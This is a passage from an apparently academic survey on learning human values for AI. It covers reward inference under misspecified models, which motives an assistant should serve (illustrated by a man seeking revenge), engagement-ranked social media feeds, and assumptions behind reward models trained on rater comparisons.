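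Suppose the woman has no present bias and a constant discount factor of 0.89 per period, but the assistant assumes 0.90. Fruit brings 2 now and 8 later, as before, and cake brings 8 now. She eats the fruit. The second row of the table adds a loan with Φ equal to −200 in the state after she eats fruit and 0 elsewhere.

| Reward function | Fruit, now | Fruit, later | Fruit in total at 0.90 | Fruit in total at 0.89 | Cake |
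|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her real wants | 2 | 8 | 9.2 | 9.12 | 8 |
| With the loan | −178 | 208 | 9.2 | 7.12 | 8 |

At the assumed discount rate, the two reward functions give the same total and predict the same behaviour, so the assistant can't tell them apart. At her true rate, the first favours fruit and the second favours cake. An assistant that had settled on the second and then learned her true rate would start serving cake.

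Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 for most unrelated pairs. They proved that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. This holds for every behavioural model whose predictions stay the same when the rewards are changed by adding a loan repaid with interest at the model's own discount rate. Such models include perfect rationality, noisy rationality and probably any other model with ordinary discounting. Designers can't easily avoid getting the discount factor wrong, because published estimates of how much people discount the future vary a good deal.

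An observer who is wrong about the environment's dynamics has the same problem. Someone who tries to step right on an icy grid might land straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal chances. One reward function gives 1 for each of these landings. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the ice, so watching her there can't separate them. On dry ground every step goes straight, so the first gives her 1 for stepping right and the second gives her −1. An observer who slightly misjudges how the ice affects her steps has a milder version of this problem, but Skalse and Abate proved that a sufficiently odd reward function can make the resulting error just as large.

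Their third result concerns people who are almost indifferent. Someone who slightly prefers cake to fruit might eat cake on 51% of evenings, and someone who slightly prefers fruit might eat cake on 49%. A model that is off by two percentage points could confuse them and get the preference backwards. Skalse and Abate don't find this very worrying in itself, since few people are that close to indifferent about everything. But requiring large rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward function may consist mostly of loans.

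If the model is exactly right and the assistant stays in the kitchen where it learned, loans do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that observing noisily rational behaviour is then enough to rank all policies correctly. They also proved that this guarantee no longer holds if the dynamics or the discount factor change after learning, even with a perfect model. The inferred and true reward functions may then be as far apart as the measure allows.

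### Why the verdicts differ

The two groups made different choices about almost everything.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reward functions | Only one fits the observations best | Many fit equally well |
| Size of an error | Distance between the numbers in θ | Difference in how policies rank |
| What the guarantee covers | The average over possible observations | Every possible reward function |

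The first row matters most. A loan changes the reward function without changing behaviour. If θ can vary in that direction, the logarithm of each action's probability stays constant, so no positive c satisfies strong log-concavity. Assuming strong log-concavity therefore excludes the changes in reward that produce the negative results on discounting. Hong and colleagues say that they set aside the question of whether behaviour determines a single reward function. Their theorem applies once designers have reduced a person's wants to a few numbers that can be inferred from her behaviour. It can't apply to a system that places no restrictions on the reward at each step.

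Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by distance. Doubling all of a person's rewards gives a reward function far from the original, even though the person's choices stay the same. Two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite choices. This criticism seems fair. The two sides disagree less about new environments than one might expect, because Hong and colleagues concede that some environments magnify small errors in the reward function and that they can't limit the harm in an environment they know nothing about.

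The worst case depends on strange wants, and the smaller the error in the discount factor, the stranger they must be to do any damage. The loan has to exceed 112 to make cake look better than fruit when the error is 0.01, and 1,192 when it is 0.001. If the woman's dinner can't bring her more than 10 or less than −10 at any one time, no loan can be larger than 20, and an error of 0.01 shifts the comparison by at most 0.2. Only near-ties could then come out wrong. Simplicity can't separate wants from planning as a whole, but here the planner is fixed except for one number, and a learner that favors simple reward functions even slightly would avoid one that needlessly contains −178 and 208.

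Skalse and Abate discuss restrictions of this kind. If the true reward function probably belongs to some limited set, and the learner always picks from that set, the guarantee only needs to hold within it. In an extreme case from their earlier paper, where only one step in the environment carries reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. But the designers have to be right about the set, and small shifts add up over long sequences of choices. So a slightly wrong discount factor is probably a minor problem for a dinner assistant and a more serious one for a system that plans years ahead.

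### The wrong bias and the missing option

Mistaking which bias a person has is different from misjudging how strong it is. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with different biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an illusion of control. They used simulations because nobody can assign a bias to a real person or check the results against a record of people's real reward functions.

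A system that treated a biased person as merely noisy could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its starting assumptions. With 64 possible reward functions, a system that has learned nothing gives the true one a probability of 1 in 64. A system that assumes the wrong bias can become confident of a wrong answer and give the true one a much lower probability than that. A system that assumed the right type of bias, but only roughly the right strength, still did better than one that assumed noise.

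They also found that a bias can make preferences easier to infer, provided the system models the bias correctly. In one of their examples, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in her lane whether or not she likes going fast, so her driving doesn't reveal her preference. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which does reveal it. In 20 small random environments, every bias except the one based on prospect theory made inference easier than perfect rationality did, at some strength of the bias. That comparison favors the biases because it uses the best strength for each, and many of the other strengths made inference harder.

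Skalse and Abate leave open whether their result on discount factors extends to hyperbolic discounting, but the small example of the woman choosing between fruit and cake suggests that present bias removes some of the ambiguity. With β at one half, fruit scored 6 against cake's 8 in the evening, and 5 against 4 in the morning. If fruit brought 6 immediately and no health benefit later, it would still score 6 in the evening, so she would eat the cake either way. But it would score only 3 in the morning, so she asks for the lock only if the health benefit is real. A person who discounted steadily would make the same choice at both times, with or without the health benefit, so the assistant would learn nothing from the morning choice.

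A system can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Errors like this build up quickly. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking it equally likely that the woman prefers fruit by 2 or cake by 2, and somebody has left the fruit where she can't see it. Each time she eats the cake, the noisily rational model multiplies the odds that she prefers cake by 7.4. After five evenings the odds are about 22,000 to 1, although she never had a choice. Although wrongly assuming that she knew about the fruit sounds like a small mistake, the model error is again about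 2.1 if she does prefer fruit. Rare but drastic failures of this sort don't contradict Hong and colleagues' theorem, because the errors behind them are large by its measure.

Freedman and colleagues used simulated maps to test five ways a robot can be wrong about which options a person has, with 24 cases of each. The typical loss was zero for all five, because the robot still ended up with a good enough plan. They also proved that under certain symmetrical conditions the expected loss is zero, since assuming too many options helps about as often as assuming too few hurts, and vice versa. The worst losses came when the best option wasn't open to the person and the real and assumed lists each contained an option the other lacked. These losses were around ten times as large as the worst losses from the two most similar kinds of mistake. In the extreme case, the person's choice looks like the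 worst one on the robot's list for someone with her real wants, so the robot's beliefs shift strongly towards the opposite of what she wants.

In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people may well do when they hear the word "goal". A route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere would have suited her better, but she never thought of it. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected it, so it drew badly wrong conclusions about what she wanted.

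### Watching in better places

An assistant can reduce the ambiguity of observing a single kitchen if it can arrange what it observes. Amin and Singh, and later Cao and his colleagues, proved that observing behavior in a few well-chosen environments can identify a reward function if the observer knows the planner. The loan example suggests that this also helps when the assistant's model of the planner is slightly wrong.

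Suppose the assistant could delay the later benefit of the fruit by one more period. At the assumed discount factor of 0.90, the fruit would then be worth 2 + 0.81 × 8 = 8.48 under the woman's real wants, still more than the cake. Under the reward function with the loan, it would be worth −178 + 0.81 × 208, or about −9.5. If she eats the fruit, that one dinner rules out the loan, along with every loan below about −5.3. At her true discount factor, the remaining loans can lower the value of the fruit by at most about 0.05, from 9.12 to 9.07, which is still well above the value of the cake. The assistant still has the wrong discount factor, but the error is now harmless for this decision. If she sometimes chooses by mistake, it would take several dinners to rule out the same loans.

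The same idea applies to hidden options. Putting the fruit next to the cake once is an easy way to find out whether she had overlooked it. New situations are harder to arrange for larger decisions, and people may behave differently when they know someone has set up a choice to study them.

A system can also infer goals from poor performances if it has trained on similar ones with known goals, as Schwarzer and colleagues found with their robot arm. Someone who is still learning may even be more informative than an expert. If a player's landings get closer to the left edge of the screen with practice, the landing pad is probably on the left, even if she crashes every time. That inference needs an assumption too, that practice brings people closer to what they want. The assumption is more plausible for someone learning a game than for someone acquiring a taste for cake.

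### How to find out with real people

Testing any of this on people requires knowing beforehand what they want, which is difficult, so Chan and colleagues simulated people instead. Economists often avoid this difficulty by paying participants for particular outcomes. An experimenter could tell each player privately how much money each of five objects in a game is worth to her, record her play on one map, and infer the five values with several behavioural models of differing accuracy. The experimenter would know the true values and could therefore calculate each model's error at those values, as Hong and colleagues' theorem requires.

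The important step would be to measure how much of the available money a plan based on the inferred values would earn on a second map, with other routes and longer delays. If losses for nearly every player shrink steadily as the models improve, the optimistic theorem describes people fairly well. If the models of some players have very small errors but still lead to large losses on the new map, the pessimistic theorems matter in practice. The experimenters should report the worst cases as well as the average, because the typical loss in Freedman and colleagues' simulations was zero and did not reveal the worst failures.

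The experimenters could test log-concavity directly with the same players by raising the payment for one object in steps and counting how often players chose each route. A route that became less popular and then more popular again would violate the condition.

Even a good result would cover only part of the problem. The experimenters gave people the goal of earning money for objects in a game, and people may pursue that goal in a simpler way than they pursue food, health or their housemates' good opinion. A designer could use such a result to decide how accurately to model a person's planning, but would first need to know which of that person's wants the assistant should serve.

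## Whether desires, rules or considered approval should count

Even if researchers had the right theory of a man's motivation, with every number in it correct, they would still have to decide which of his motives an AI should serve. Turchin argues that using a theory of motivation to pick out a person's "true values" goes beyond description, because it requires a judgement about what is good. In one of his examples, a person meets a snail, and almost everyone would want an AI to count the person's rewards and ignore the snail's. That judgement may well be right, but it doesn't come from observing the two of them. Some theories have such a judgement built in. Freud's theory covered neurosis as well as the mind, so anyone who adopts it also adopts a view about which motives are symptoms.

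Now take a man whose business partner emptied their firm's account and left him with the debts. He longs to hurt the partner and imagines it most days. He also believes violence is wrong, and he has never hit anyone. In calmer moments he wishes he didn't feel the longing. Late one night he asks an AI assistant where the partner lives now.

If his desires count, the assistant should give him the address. If his rule counts, it should refuse, though the rule doesn't require him to stop hating the partner. If his considered approval counts, it should refuse and perhaps help him get over the longing. Even a perfect theory, which would include all of these motives and predict what he will do, wouldn't settle whether the assistant should give him the address.

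### Desires and where they came from

The argument for counting desires is that the man actually feels them. He may repeat his rule because he was brought up to, and he may disapprove of his longing because he thinks a decent person would. He has less obvious reason to invent the longing. Turchin notes that people asked about their values tend to mention the ones they approve of, since these sound better, but that basic drives influence their behavior more.

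Desires also have a common origin in evolution, which might make them easier to study. Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, proposes that "human values" should mean the preferences about outcomes that people evolved to have, from a liking for parks and seashores to a sense of fairness. AI systems could then investigate human values as a scientific question, without waiting for philosophers to agree about ethics. Evolutionary theory also helps predict where desires will misfire, as a love of sugar does when sugar is cheap. Dearnaley doesn't expect the theory to rank every outcome. Killing everyone is clearly wrong according to evolved human intuitions, but societies can still strike different balances consistent with those intuitions, such as between individual rights and group cohesion.

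This proposal less clearly favours the man's longing. Dearnaley counts two sorts of adaptation as human values: wants that serve the reproductive success of a person and his relatives, and compromises that let groups cooperate. A person may want all the money in every bank vault in town, but people have also evolved to live in societies that punish bank robbers. The man's longing and his aversion to violence could both be adaptations, since striking back may deter cheats and restraint may prevent feuds. Even if both are, an assistant would still have to choose between them.

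A commenter on the proposal objected that evolved values conflict and include a taste for dominance that would be dangerous in an AI. Dearnaley replied that the definition covers only the values on which most people agree. This restriction probably rules out exterminating humanity, but it is less helpful on revenge, about which people disagree a good deal.

Evolutionary origins may even count against a value. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that he was given a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true, but he no longer has any reason to hold it. Similarly, in an *evolutionary debunking argument*, a moral belief is unjustified because natural selection shaped it and natural selection doesn't track moral truth. Dale and Saad cite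 the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's attempt to debunk retribution. If people who struck back were cheated less often, their descendants would feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not wrongdoers actually deserve it.

This argument works better against the man's belief that his partner deserves a beating than against his longing to beat him. Hunger evolved too, and nobody thinks that refutes it. Someone who counts desires simply because people have them can therefore accept the whole argument and still count the longing. Dale and Saad reply in effect that debunking matters even for an AI that only follows preferences, because people may prefer that it take the best available evidence into account. The man might well prefer this, since he already dislikes the longing and learning where it came from could help him disown it.

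Debunking arguments can also undermine more beliefs than intended. The philosopher Richard Joyce argues that people's moral sense as a whole evolved to foster cooperation. If that undermines moral beliefs, it undermines the man's rule against violence along with his belief in payback. Dale and Saad worry that an AI trained to discard tribal prejudice might go on to discard people's special concern for their friends and families. They think an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, because a mistaken change could make a safe AI dangerous, whereas an AI that was already dangerous would remain so even after a correct change.

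Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AIs with different moral outlooks, which acts only when a majority or all of its members agree. To test this, they would set up three copies of GPT-4 as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges acts by duties rather than results) and a believer in common-sense morality. The copies would see made-up evidence that evolution explains away the belief that premature death is bad, then vote on whether to kill a fictional person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. One vote against would block the killing. This is a sensible precaution when doing nothing is safe, but they concede that it suits motorway driving much less well, because doing nothing there can be dangerous.

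Turchin's warning about wants that lose their usual limits applies here too. The man's longing competes with fear of prison, tiredness and perhaps pity, and an AI that took over only the longing would lack these checks. Turchin gives the example of someone who wants to consume more and also wants a small ecological footprint. Together these wants produce a fairly moderate life, but on its own the first has no limit and the second is best satisfied by ceasing to exist. He also points out that people enjoy violence in games and on television, so an AI that extrapolated from what they enjoy could create a nightmare.

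An assistant can serve the man without acquiring his longing. It then wouldn't be vengeful itself, but it could still do harm by obeying him. The objection also applies to rules, since an AI that adopted only the rule against violence and tried to minimize violence might lock everyone up.

### Rules and roles

One advantage of rules is that they take other people into account. The partner presumably doesn't want to be hit, and knowing the man's own desires, however fully, doesn't show how much that should matter. Turchin makes this point about Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. An AI can't learn such a principle by observing one person or deduce it from mathematics, so somebody has to supply it. Turchin also prefers codified norms, such as laws, because he finds his own wants fragile and poorly defined.

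*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a fuller case for norms. It argues that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from their values and from reasons, often differently in different settings. It therefore proposes that the people an AI system affects should negotiate standards suited to its role, and that the system should follow those standards. A good general assistant, on this account, doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. It helps people make hard choices without deciding for them, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and respects third parties.

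They mention a case much like the man's. If a person wishes harm out of anger, an assistant might dissuade them from acting "against their better nature", and it might refuse a direct request to hurt someone. The man's request falls somewhere in between, because he has asked only for an address. A system that serves court papers for a law firm could properly look it up. A general assistant that has read his last twenty messages about the partner probably shouldn't, but it could offer to help him sue.

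Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already train AI on norms but usually call it training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the system learns to produce the kind they rate higher. But the raters usually judge which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would enjoy more. A rater who would love to see the partner punched can still rate the refusal higher.

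For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment to find out what the field means by "values". They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in their place, and 9% based values on principles. In 87%, the method involved maximising a utility function. Smart and colleagues conclude that the field has adopted a view of human nature from economics, mostly without arguing for it.

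The lack of definitions is striking, though the readers agreed on that question only about three quarters of the time. The figure for preferences is less surprising. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cite four well-known works on learning from human feedback, so they were bound to find a lot of preferences. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right about what raters do, some of those preferences are really judgements about rules. A developer who never says whether she is collecting preferences or judgements about rules may not notice when the two conflict.

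The main objection to rules is that they can be bad. Suppose the man had grown up with a code of honour that required him to beat anyone who cheated his family, and had come to hate it. An assistant that followed his community's rules would give him the address and perhaps remind him of his duty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many norms are oppressive and can shape people's preferences against their own interests. Ratings can have the same fault. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a system trained on their judgements will probably permit it. One remedy Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss is to give more weight to the people whom a mistake would harm. That seems right for insults, but it requires deciding first what counts as harm, and the family with the code of honour would say that the man's restraint harms them.

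Rules can also be mere display. Turchin borrows Robin Hanson's suspicion that people often profess a norm to show which group they belong to. His example is the Christian teaching to turn the other cheek, which has not prevented religious wars. Perhaps the man says violence is wrong but would be delighted if someone else broke his partner's jaw. An assistant that followed his rule would then not be serving anything he cares about, but it would still be protecting the partner, which is a good reason to follow the rule whatever his motive for professing it.

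That reason doesn't apply when nobody else is affected. If the man asks for help keeping to a diet, and his only reason for saying he wants to diet is to please his doctor, there is no partner to protect.

### Approval of one's own desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in caring which of their desires move them to act. He called a creature that doesn't care a *wanton*, even if its desires conflict. Frankfurt contrasted it with an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but also wants the craving not to move him. When he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it. The man with the grudge is in a similar position, and an assistant that gave him the address would be helping him act on a longing he is fighting. This suggests that the assistant should help him resist it.

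It is unclear what taking his side involves. *Frankfurt's Theory* retells Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for drugs so that she can understand her patients, but doesn't want to take any. So wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Similarly, the man might want the longing gone, or he might only want never to give in to it. If he only wants not to give in, an assistant that tried to rid him of the longing would be tampering with an anger that he may consider a proper response to being robbed.

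It is also unclear why a desire about a desire should have more authority than any other. The man's disapproval of his longing is itself a desire, and he may have picked it up from his parents without thinking about it. If it needs the support of a further desire, then that desire needs support too, and so on without end. The philosopher Scanlon points out that a desire might belong to someone because of its role in his life or its relation to his other desires, even if he never freely adopted it. By that test, a grudge the man has nursed every day for years could be more his own than a wish he has on quiet Sundays.

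People can plan revenge patiently and in detail, so Muehlhauser's proposal to count only the brain's planning system doesn't fit the case very well as a way to avoid this question. If the man values his partner's suffering, good planning will get him more of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, applied the idea of considered approval to everyone at once. Under his 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, an AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. The man, for instance, might feel differently if he learned that someone had blackmailed his partner into taking the money. The AI would then act on the wishes that converge. Dearnaley doubts that anyone can tell whether this process converges, or whether it has only one end point, and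 reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it was published. But Dearnaley returns to something like it for desires that no longer suit people's surroundings, such as the love of sugar, because evolutionary psychology can't settle whether to respect them.

Reflection could end in different places. Suppose, for example, that the man finds three claims plausible: his partner should suffer for what he did, violence is wrong, and nothing short of violence would make the partner suffer. He can hold any two of them, but not all three. If he considers them one at a time and accepts each one that fits with those he has already accepted, he will reject whichever he considers last.

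| Claim he considers last | Where he ends up |
|---|---|
| His partner should suffer | He lets the matter go |
| Violence is wrong | He plans the beating |
| Only violence would do | He looks for another punishment, such as a lawsuit |

He has the same information in each case, and each result is consistent. Real people can go back and reconsider, so their conclusions may depend less on the order than his do. But if they do depend on it, an AI that guides someone's reflection can choose the conclusion by choosing what to bring up first. One of the three conclusions is the beating, so considered approval does not rule out violence.

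More information wouldn't always help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI can reasonably follow the preferences a person would have if better informed, as long as learning is the only thing that changes them. But people's values also drift, adapt to bad conditions, or change because they decide to live differently. If the man no longer cares about the money in ten years, he may have forgiven his partner or got used to being poor, so his later view isn't necessarily better informed.

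Under Armstrong's plan for combining preferences, the man's wish would only reduce the weight of his longing. That makes the order of his thoughts matter less, but somebody has to decide how much the wish should count.

### The economists' version

Welfare economists faced this problem before AI researchers did. They traditionally assumed that people have stable preferences and are better off when they get what they prefer. Thoma (2020) notes that this approach is appealing for its humility, since the economist doesn't presume to know what is good for other people. The approach has problems when people choose differently in different settings for no apparent reason.

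Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to defer to people's choices without relying on a theory of the mind. Roughly, they rank option x above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Where the person's choices conflict, they leave the options unranked. They show that under weak assumptions the resulting rankings are never circular, and that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* explains that this approach requires no assumptions about a person's underlying aims, which may be impossible to verify.

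The man could have gone looking for his partner on any night of the past year, but he never did. His choices therefore rank staying at home above attacking his partner, without anyone having to decide which motive was the real one. But if he gets drunk and attacks his partner once, his choices no longer give a consistent ranking, despite 364 nights of restraint. An economist could restore the ranking by discarding choices made when drunk, but Turchin asks why an AI should count the values of sober people and ignore those of drunk ones. There are decent answers, but they rely on judgments about what is good for people, which the criterion was meant to avoid.

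The criterion also covers only options the man has faced. So far an attack has always carried a risk of prison. If an assistant could arrange one without that risk, his past choices wouldn't show whether he would want it. They also don't reveal his wish to be rid of the longing, unless someone has offered him a way to do that.

Other economists do overrule choices. They treat inconsistent ones as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and perfect self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology accounts for the shell's biases and lapses of attention, but nobody explains how the agent inside it thinks or where its preferences come from.

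An experiment on coffee mugs shows how hard it can be to tell which choices are mistakes. Students who were asked to choose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug first and asked what they would sell it for valued it at a median of $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. It makes little sense for next week's snack to depend on today's hunger, but that doesn't make the healthy snack the rational choice.

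Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one, she has almost certainly made a mistake. The man's case is more like the snacks. An economist who asks what he would do with perfect self-control has already assumed that the self is the part of him that wants to stay at home. If self-control instead meant controlling his squeamishness, he might go out and hit someone.

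*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later defence of the approach, argues that purified preferences needn't come from an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether his attitudes fit together. This answers the complaint about psychology fairly well. But the man's attitudes would fit together whether his reflection ended in forgiveness, a lawsuit or a beating, so we can't use coherence alone to choose among them.

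### What evidence could change

Some of this dispute depends on facts researchers could find out, such as whether revenge would satisfy the man. People can want something without enjoying it when they get it, so he might long to hit his partner and feel no better afterwards. If that turned out to be typical, it would give people who count desires because satisfying them feels good a reason to refuse him, but not people who think getting what one wants is valuable in itself.

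Researchers could also check whether people keep their rules when they believe nobody will find out, which would help distinguish rules people believe in from rules they follow for show. Comparisons across cultures and species could strengthen or weaken the claim that natural selection produced the urge to retaliate. These comparisons couldn't test the other premise of the debunking argument, that natural selection doesn't track moral truth, because that would require an independent way to know what is morally true.

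The easiest question to test is probably whether people's conclusions depend on the path their reflection takes. Researchers could recruit several hundred people with real grievances, present the same considerations to each in a random order, and ask a month later what each person thought should happen. If the order made almost no difference, an AI could rely on considered approval with more confidence, at least for grievances. If it made a large difference, designers who wanted to use considered approval would have to choose an order and defend the choice. If the AI talked participants through the considerations, their satisfaction would not prove that it had understood them, because it might have produced their approval itself.

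Suppose all the results were in and showed that the man would enjoy his revenge, that he keeps his rule even when nobody is watching, and that he always ends up wishing he didn't have the longing. Someone who thinks only felt satisfaction matters could accept all of this and still count the longing. The assistant needn't settle that disagreement here, because the partner's right not to be attacked is reason enough to keep the address from the man. But he might ask instead for a nightly summary of his partner's misfortunes, compiled from public records. He would enjoy it, it would break no rule of his, and in the morning he would wish he hadn't read it. The partner would never know, so the assistant would have to decide from the man's motives alone.

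## What systems trained on human choices have learned

Companies that run news feeds and chatbots already decide which motives to serve for hundreds of millions of people, though they rarely describe it that way. A feed that showed the man more bad news about his former partner whenever he lingered on such posts would serve his desire. A feed that relied on a survey each morning about which posts he was glad to have seen would come closer to serving his considered approval. Most feeds work the first way, because lingering is easy to record and people seldom answer surveys.

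### One more post

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a feed to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. They argue that online platforms make the same mistake when they treat *engagement*, such as clicks, likes and time spent, as a sign of what users want. To show that this can happen without greed, they model a platform that aims only to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay.

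Each user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. It gets an average benefit v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. The time an item takes would be worth W elsewhere. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can stop her. On average, a visit gives her

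net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and lasts for

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items her reflective self wants, and the second covers the extra ones she scrolls through after it wants to stop. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, her reflective self wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens for these values as the platform picks content with more impulsive appeal.

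| Impulsive appeal (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. The platform would see engagement double and then vanish. If it had instead found content that held her reflective self's interest for longer, with q at 0.875 and p at 0, her visits would also have lasted 8 items, but each would have given her a benefit of 8 instead of 2. The platform can't tell from the length of a visit which of these has happened.

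Impulsive appeal isn't always bad. Suppose more appealing items are also somewhat better, so that v is 2 + 0.8p. Her benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero at a p of about 0.9. Her visits grow over the same range, from 5 items to 6 and then to more than 13, so longer visits accompany a rising benefit at first and a falling one later.

Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption, like favouring the woman's morning ranking of cake and fruit over her evening one. The user in their model also forecasts her own weakness correctly, so opening the app doesn't leave her worse off on average. They mention experiments in which some people who gave up social media seemed happier, which the model could explain only if its users misjudged how long they would stay on the app.

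### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared a real feed with what its users said they wanted. Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would, for example, reply, retweet or stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. For each tweet, they reported how angry, sad, anxious or happy its author seemed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

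The table gives the difference in ratings between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent tweets, measured in standard deviations, which show how much the ratings normally vary.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the algorithm's average tweet angrier than about 68% of the recent tweets. The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms want people to come back. Readers felt a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

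So by users' own account, ranking by engagement did slightly better than no ranking for tweets in general, but not for political tweets. Even the general result is a small gain for a system built to find what people want. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, as one would expect if part of its success came from impulsive appeal. But those experiments covered the whole feed, so they don't show that the unwanted political tweets kept people there.

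Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side than Twitter's feed did, and about as much towards the other side. Users' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

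It seems more likely that many users sincerely want a feed that agrees with them than that they say they dislike angry politics only because it sounds good, as a display theorist could object. Some may be answering to look good, but such people would presumably have turned down attacks on their opponents too, and users mostly kept those. In an earlier study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, so political loyalty may be more deliberate than other kinds.

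Ranking tweets by users' considered preferences instead of their impulses therefore made the feed more pleasant for them but no fairer to anyone else. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility to opponents fell considerably and users saw no more of their own side than before. That rule relies on a judgement about what is good for society that didn't come from the users.

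The results are limited by the tweets available. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so a platform with millions to choose from might have found polite opponents whom users were glad to read. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats. The effects may not last, either. Andrew Guess and colleagues changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months during an election campaign and found no significant effect on how those people felt about the other party.

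### What a rating says about the rater

Chatbots learn from choices more deliberate than scrolling. Human raters choose between pairs of answers, and a second system, the *reward model*, learns from their choices to score answers. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. They fit the reward model by assuming that raters are noisily rational, meaning that the odds of a rater picking an answer that scores d higher than the other are e^d to 1.

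The formula doesn't specify what the raters are scoring. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that nearly all work of this kind had assumed that people compare the total reward collected in each of two clips of behaviour. They propose that people instead judge regret, which in machine learning means how far behaviour falls short of the best available.

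Suppose a delivery van is four steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so on the first theory a rater would be equally likely to pick either. The van in the first clip did the best it could, so its regret is 0. The van in the second clip has taken two steps and is now six steps away, so its trip will take at least eight steps instead of four, and its regret is 4. On the regret theory, the odds of a rater picking the first clip are e⁴ to 1, a probability of about 98%.

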